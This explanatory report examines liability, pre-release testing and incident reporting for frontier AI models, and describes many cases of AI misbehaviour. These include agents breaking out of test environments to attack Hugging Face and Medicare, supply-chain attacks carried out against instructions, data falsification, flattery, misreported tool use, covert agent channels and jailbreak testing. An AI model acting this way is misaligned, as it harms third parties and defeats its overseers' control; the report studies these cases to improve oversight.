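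This policy reaches the best result in the model, without liability. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge the result by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will keep good products off the market. The test is also useful only if the government can reverse the release. When it can't, they conclude that the government should allow a product at the start if expected benefits exceed expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

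They also write that for liability to work better, developers would have to know much more about the risks than the regulator does, largely agree with it about how serious those risks are, and be unable to escape paying. The legal scholar Steven Shavell had set out similar conditions for accidents in general decades earlier.

### When liability is not enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways of making people take care. Under liability, a court makes them pay after they have harmed someone. Under safety regulation, an official tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell identifies four considerations that determine which is better.

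The first is who knows more about the product. If a company understands it much better than officials do, liability lets the company choose the precautions. This is a strong argument for liability in AI, because developers know most about how they trained their models. The argument is weaker for a danger that spreads across many companies, since each may see only its own part.

Whether the developer can pay for the damage also matters. In the earlier example with $10 billion of permanent damage, suppose the developer would receive all the benefits of its product but has only $3 billion to lose. Even with an instant response, a review would cost about $123 million and save society $300 million in expected harm. It would save the developer at most $90 million, so the developer would skip it.

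A company also has less reason to prevent harm when it is less likely to be sued, and victims may not be able to show who harmed them. By the time asbestos workers fell ill, it was often hard to show whose dust was responsible. Someone who loses money to a fraud written with AI may never learn which model the criminal used.

The last consideration is administrative cost. Courts work only when someone sues, while reviewers must also examine harmless products. Liability therefore costs less to administer when harm is rare, as long as the harm is small enough for the company to pay for.

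Shavell (1983), in the working-paper version, concluded that governments should directly regulate activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) shows that liability and regulation each fall short alone. Regulators lack information, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better, because liability still gives a company that has passed an official review a reason to deal with dangers the reviewers didn't know about.

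### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations start from a probability, which for frontier AI is mostly a matter of judgement. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 per cent for their example. They took the median answer from a survey of AI experts about existential risk, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. They admit that this and the other values are hugely uncertain.

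A government can sometimes decide without knowing the exact chance of harm. In the first example, with $10 billion of permanent damage and an instant response, reviewing first costs less if the chance of harm is above about 2 per cent. Officials who can't agree whether the chance is 5 or 20 per cent can still agree to hold a review. Officials who think it is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent can't decide this way, because that range includes 2 per cent.

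The calculation is less helpful when the possible harm is very large. If the permanent damage were $1 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 would justify the same review, and nobody can measure such a small probability for a new technology. People who imagine a bad enough disaster can therefore justify almost any delay, and opponents with no better evidence can reject it by choosing a smaller number.

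Collingridge's problem of ignorance also remains. When nobody has imagined a harm, s, the share of harmful products that a review catches, is close to zero. Tests and past incidents can give some evidence of catch rates and response times for frontier AI, but only for the kinds of harm that people have looked for or already seen. For other kinds, a longer review does little good, and a government can reduce the damage only by responding faster or limiting how much of it becomes permanent.

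## What testing a model before release can establish

Whether a review is worth the delay depends largely on the share of harmful products it catches. For a frontier model, reviewers first choose which harms to look for and how much ability would be too much. They test what the model can do and try to draw out its full ability, then test how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. Someone then uses the results to argue that release is safe enough, and someone else accepts or rejects that argument.

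GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates most of these steps because both the company and several outside organisations tested it.

### Harms and thresholds

A threshold turns a general worry into a specific capability that testers can look for. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack a range of well-defended systems without human direction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model at that level.

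OpenAI based this conclusion on what Astra did in its tests. In one, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file and ended with Astra running commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Testers can disagree about where a threshold should be. In the security company Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did much better than an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the top level, "Elite". A reviewer whose threshold was solving an Elite challenge would have cleared the model, which OpenAI classed as Critical.

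### Finding the limit of a model's ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no planted route for the model to find. The model started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems.

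AISI published the results in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run.

In some ways the test made the models look more dangerous than they would be in use. Their safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the deputy technology chief of the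 National Cyber Security Centre, a UK government agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

In other ways, the test may have understated the models' abilities. AISI says that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*, and testers never know when they have finished. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes which tasks models can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving.

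A high score can also be misleading. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run to see whether the model solved the problem or cheated.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR, which measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, has said that its tests can no longer measure the longest tasks models can handle. Zero Energy now has the same problem with the Astra models. If a model passes every test, evaluators know it is at least as capable as the hardest test requires, but not how much more capable it is.

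Customers were using both models before these results were published. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale had stricter safeguards.

### Test scores and real uplift

A computer network is fairly easy to simulate for testing because cyberattacks already happen on computers. Biology is harder to test because someone has to do the laboratory work. Language models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a reviewer wants to know whether a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous. Researchers call this help *uplift*.

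In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

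Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69 per cent of their users managed, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

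The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches some skills better than reading instructions.

The trial is good evidence that test scores can overstate uplift, but weaker evidence that the uplift was small. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests the models gave some help that the final count did not capture.

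The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. On the other hand, the models it tested are now old. Two developers released new models during the eight-week trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would hold back each model until it was out of date. In practice, reviewers have to rely on test scores and decide how much to discount them.

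### What a model tends to do

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI measured how often the model misbehaved in a simulation based on real incidents. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond the exercise and attack software on the internet. The model could not reach any real systems, because other AI models generated all the responses.

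In the results OpenAI published at release, Astra misbehaved this way in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In a fuller report later in September, AISI counted completed *supply chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

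Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. A reviewer could see Astra's asking as cautious or its going ahead as reckless, and the percentage alone isn't enough to decide between the two readings.

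In OpenAI's own test, however, Astra did better than Sol. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had each model carry out the next step of every task in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and 73 of Sol's. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI described Astra as the better-behaved model.

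Both results can be right, because OpenAI sampled ordinary office work and AISI chose a rare situation in which misbehaviour was likely. Neither result gives Astra's rate of misbehaviour across all uses. A company that wants help with its code will care more about OpenAI's result, and one that runs hacking exercises will care more about AISI's.

Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because it had so little time. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how they tend to behave.

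Such tests also carry some risk. In a different AISI exercise, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Once a model can do something dangerous, its safety depends on the safeguards that stop people from using that ability. Testers try to get past these safeguards with *jailbreaks* (messages written to make a model help with something it should refuse) and *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads).

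OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions in one test, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. That is an 18-fold drop in failures. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series.

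This step assumes that testers attack as cleverly as real attackers will. In one test, OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacking program it had not used in training. This shows whether the model can resist more than the particular tricks it was trained on, but the test cannot cover tricks that people invent later. In February 2026, AISI described an automated attack that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

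### What a thousand clean trials allow

A model that never fails in 1,000 test runs could still have a failure rate above zero, because the testers might have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is 0.3 per cent for 1,000 runs.

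If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative of real use. If testers wrote 50 prompts and reworded each one 20 times, they might have learned little more than they would from 50 trials, and the limit would be closer to 6 per cent. If human or automated graders miss half of the failures, the limit doubles. If customers use the model for something the testers never tried, the rule sets no limit on failures in that use.

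OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks is much larger than most tests. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which the company reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. The rule of three therefore puts the upper limit on the rate of such cases at about 1 in 18,000, or roughly 550 in 10 million similar tasks. That limit is reassuring if each case would only inconvenience an engineer, but much less so if one could be an attack on a hospital.

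The same arithmetic shows why success in a capability test is more informative than failure. After 12 successes in 12 runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. After 12 failures, the success rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent, which would be enough for an attacker who can afford several runs at $168 each.

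### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they also measure how close the model came to failing. A language model produces its answers partly by chance, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of a dangerous answer to each question. For a specific dangerous sentence, the researchers can calculate this chance from the model's own probabilities, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

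Most questions have a tiny chance of producing a dangerous answer, but a few have a much larger one. As testers try more questions, the highest chance they find rises, and Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern. They take the ten riskiest questions in a small test, fit a line to a transformed version of their probabilities, and extend it to the number of questions people will ask after release.

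In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10^6) chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest question |
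|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But based on the forecast, the developer would expect trouble before the model had answered a million questions.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, mainly with questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the figure was 72 per cent. Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method overestimated the danger more often than it underestimated it, which is the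 safer mistake for a reviewer.

The forecasts were checked only up to about 100,000 questions, though popular models answer billions. The test questions also came from the same source as the later questions used to check the forecasts. In real use, attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model, so the trend behind the forecasts may not hold when a developer most needs it to.

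### Checking predictions against use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared predictions made before a model's release with how the model behaved afterwards. They took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details and the final answer, and had the new model answer instead. They counted the bad answers in 20 categories, then did the same for real conversations after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

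The researchers fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the release. They compared predictions with real rates for the earlier models in retrospect.

Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly. In the categories where the researchers could compare the two, the new method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. Such prompts can show whether a developer has fixed an old fault, but they are a poor guide to how often people will encounter it.

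For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates barely changed between the two models. The simulation was better than that assumption when rates did change, which is when a reviewer most needs a forecast.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, a 21-fold difference. At 10 million answers a day, that would mean about 3,500 cases instead of the predicted 170. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, and estimate that without these differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, this is an engineering problem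 they can fix, but they will need another round of predictions to test whether they have fixed it.

The method can find only what occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The method also needs a record of how people used the last model, so it works best when the next one is similar. If the next model has new tools, people will make requests that nobody has made before. Outside reviewers can't easily use the method because developers keep these records private. When the researchers used a public collection of older conversations instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful.

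### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had many of the usual checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, but those checks failed to stop a fault that ordinary users noticed within days.

OpenAI wanted the updated model to respond better to feedback, remember more about users and draw on newer information. It also added a training reward based on whether ChatGPT's users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept the model from flattering people.

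OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and OpenAI's rules for the model discouraged it.

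OpenAI had to choose between good user-test results and a few people's unease, and it chose the results. But people often enjoy being flattered, so the model's flattery raised its score on a test that should have exposed the fault. Testing with more users would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT praised the feeling of hunger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

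By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's first explanation, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the fuller account on 2 May.

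The warning system worked well here because the harm was easy to see, very many people were looking, and OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. Five days was still long enough for someone to act on bad health advice, and restoring the old model would not undo that. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The new tests should catch this fault next time. Listening to uneasy testers could catch other faults, but a company under pressure to release will find that promise harder to keep.

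### Safety cases and the dispute over them

After testing a model, someone has to explain why the results justify releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument for this purpose. AISI describes it as showing that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The top claim might be that criminals will not be able to use the model for serious cyberattacks. Narrower claims support the top claim, and each rests on evidence such as a test result.

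The easiest case to make is that the model can't cause the harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing this about cyberattacks. A developer whose model has reached OpenAI's Critical level can't make this argument and has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI says it has to guard against both misuse of Astra by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. The case therefore needs evidence about jailbreaks, monitoring and the model's tendencies, all of which is less certain than a demonstration of what the model can do.

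Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, object that company frameworks claim too much confidence. Past errors support this objection. AISI's specialists built Zero Energy and still misjudged how long it would last, and OpenAI's researchers were wrong by a factor of 21 about a fault they already knew about. A long argument is also less certain than each of its parts. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent, which may be acceptable for a flattering chatbot but would not be for a nuclear reactor.

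Supporters of safety cases can accept all of this. A written argument shows which claims are weak, so outsiders can challenge them and the developer can work on them. Without one, OpenAI's managers would still have had to decide about Astra, and nobody else would have known what they were assuming. A safety case can be better than an unexplained decision even if it doesn't prove that the model is safe. But it can also make a decision the company has already made look more rigorous than it was, especially if its writers work for the people who want to release the model.

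Supporters also say testers can address the problem of unknown limits by looking for *precursor capabilities*, easier abilities that a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. A model that can't break into a weakly defended network is unlikely to break into a well-defended one. A developer can set its threshold at the easier ability and prepare safeguards before a model gains the dangerous one. Similarly, Hong and colleagues recorded how far each novice got, which could show growing uplift even while hardly anyone finishes.

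AISI's tests in 2026 show how much warning a precursor can give. In the spring it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks end to end, a fair sign that later models would succeed against harder networks. This happened sooner than AISI expected. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the harder Zero Energy network every time, but OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. A precursor is useful only if the developer tests often enough to see it and can build safeguards before the next model arrives.

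The disagreement is partly about whether to release a model when its safety is in doubt. If the worst outcome is a damaging but recoverable attack, a developer can release with a margin of safety and improve the safety case after each mistake. MIRI's objection is much stronger if the worst outcome is extinction, because nobody could correct the safety case afterwards. Tests don't measure how bad the worst outcome would be, so they can't settle this disagreement.

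### Work, institutions and habits

Testers can measure some of what a model does for a worker. AISI has run a pilot study of how much AI increases productivity on common tasks. If such a study found that people write reports 30 per cent faster, an employer could use the saved time to produce more reports, shorten the working week or dismiss some staff. The study could not show which the employer would choose, because the model and the result would be the same in each case.

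Testing a model before release can establish even less about its effects on institutions. In AISI's simulations, Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. AISI could count how often this happened. But many open-source projects rely on volunteers who accept code from strangers, and nobody can predict from that count whether they would keep doing so once any stranger might be an AI agent. Some projects might check contributors' identities, while others might close to newcomers and lose the people who would have maintained them in ten years.

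People's opinions of a model and the ways they use it can change over time. Over the eight weeks of the biology trial, the people who had the models came to think them less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that they were missing something. OpenAI noticed a larger shift after the GPT-4o update, when it found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A reviewer in 2024 could have tested how the model answered such questions, but would have had little reason to expect so many people to ask them.

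## How warnings about frontier AI have worked so far

Tests before release miss a lot, so much depends on people noticing problems later and acting on them. In 2025, users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. The warnings of 2026 were about a more serious problem, AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. In several cases, the agents did this while their developers were still testing or training them.

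### Who can raise a warning

A developer is usually in the best position to notice trouble, because it can record what its models do, what they write while reasoning and which computers they contact. But it has to monitor the right models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company had concentrated on monitoring the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, rather than research models. The research models were monitored less closely even though they often ran without the safeguards that protect customers.

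Outside victims can see damage in their own systems, but they may not know who caused it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack and worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. It still didn't know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company told law enforcement about the intrusion but could not name a suspect.

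Users are good at spotting faults that appear in a conversation, but they are less likely to notice what an agent does while it works alone on a long task. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs a security company, asks whether an employer would notice if a developer's coding agent started hacking Hugging Face. Many companies don't keep the records they would need to find out.

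Outside researchers can recognise a pattern that a victim would miss, but they usually need the developer's permission to see the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents only after the attack, when OpenAI gave them access.

Employees know about problems that have not yet hurt anyone. In November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Such warnings can come early, but they are hard for outsiders to check.

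### What the law requires developers to report

SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report *critical safety incidents*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies this term to unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that causes death or injury. The term also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

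The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved.

| Rules | What a developer reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
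| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovering the threat |
| SB 53, large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
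| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | The same | Within 5 days |
| EU code | A death | The same | Within 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The same | Within 15 days |

California's definition might not cover the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the part about deception could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI when they got round its controls to complete a task, and whether this materially increased a catastrophic risk. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, was built to collect near misses.

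The law's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, although a California State Assembly analysis describes it as running from the incident itself. Counting from discovery is fair to a developer that could not have known earlier. It also means that a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report, because it will discover fewer incidents.

The public may learn little from the reports. The law exempts them from public-records requests (text on Counsel Stack, a legal website), although officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, but it does not have to publish anything itself. Even the reports officials share may leave out what companies call trade secrets, according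 to the California news site CalMatters (2025). Secrecy can make developers more candid and keep details of security flaws from criminals. But NASA removes the names from aviation reports and still alerts anyone who can fix the hazard, whereas a rival AI developer might wait a year for a summary too general to use.

SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with the power to deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the law doesn't protect the outside organisations that evaluate models. The threshold for a catastrophic danger is also high, so an employee who reports a smaller incident may not qualify for protection.

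### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents in the order they began.

| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July | Stricter test rules and a temporary stop to some tests with internet access |
| An incident during a test of Google's Gemini | May | — | Confirmed in September | — |
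| An OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | — |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the research models |
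| An OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access | 20 September | OpenAI's automated monitor | By 25 September | An 11-day halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models |

Incidents were disclosed within days when someone noticed them as they happened. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack five days after it began because the victim had detected it. OpenAI's monitor detected the September event, so the public learned of that within about five days too. Disclosure of the other incidents took much longer. Australia's government did not hear about the Medicare breach for 84 days. At least 13 weeks passed between Anthropic's earliest breach and its announcement, and at least three months between the Gemini test and its confirmation.

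In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the breach, depending on when in August it found out, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. During the second, OpenAI already knew about the breach, and even the minimum of 10 days is twice the EU code's limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

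Four of the five incidents happened during testing or training, and the Medicare breach happened while an agent was conducting research, according to ITPro. A review before release would have come too late for most of them. In the Hugging Face case, there might never have been a review, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. A review could have helped only if OpenAI had held it before the tests and asked whether the test environment could contain the model.

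The victims suffered limited losses. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

These are only some of the incidents that have become public. In the weeks after the July attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case that OpenAI had been slow to reveal. Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

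Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. An earlier ITPro article says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches, but that figure is too vague to use as a count.

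Disclosed incidents probably differ from undisclosed ones, since an attack on a company with good security staff is more likely to come to light than one on a small website whose owner never checks the logs. The delays in the table are probably too short on average, because they leave out breaches that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's three entries don't prove that its models behave worse than its competitors', since a company that looks harder or publishes more will appear more often.

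### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's report describes in unusual detail how a warning system failed. On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an unauthorised channel, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that agents were using the same kind of channel to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

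On 5 July another alert came after the agents' activity had put an internal system out of service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the system. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the security flaw to its maker. But the incident managers did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

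The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own investigation began with an alert on 19 July about activity inside its network that had played no part in the attack. While following up the alert, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

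OpenAI detected and recorded several warning signals, but its main failures were in interpreting them and passing them on. Responders judged the activity tolerable, and managers didn't learn what an internal team had seen in May.

The delay also made the problem harder to solve. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the unauthorised channel and reach the internet. In some training runs, agents received rewards after using methods their developers had not intended, which can strengthen the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring tool was warning about.

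OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company built the system knowing what had happened, and staff had already received an alert two weeks before the attack. An earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it are more prepared to stop.

### What the warnings changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and barred them from running again. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. Six days after the first shutdown, staff found one more copy of a related model still running and shut that down too.

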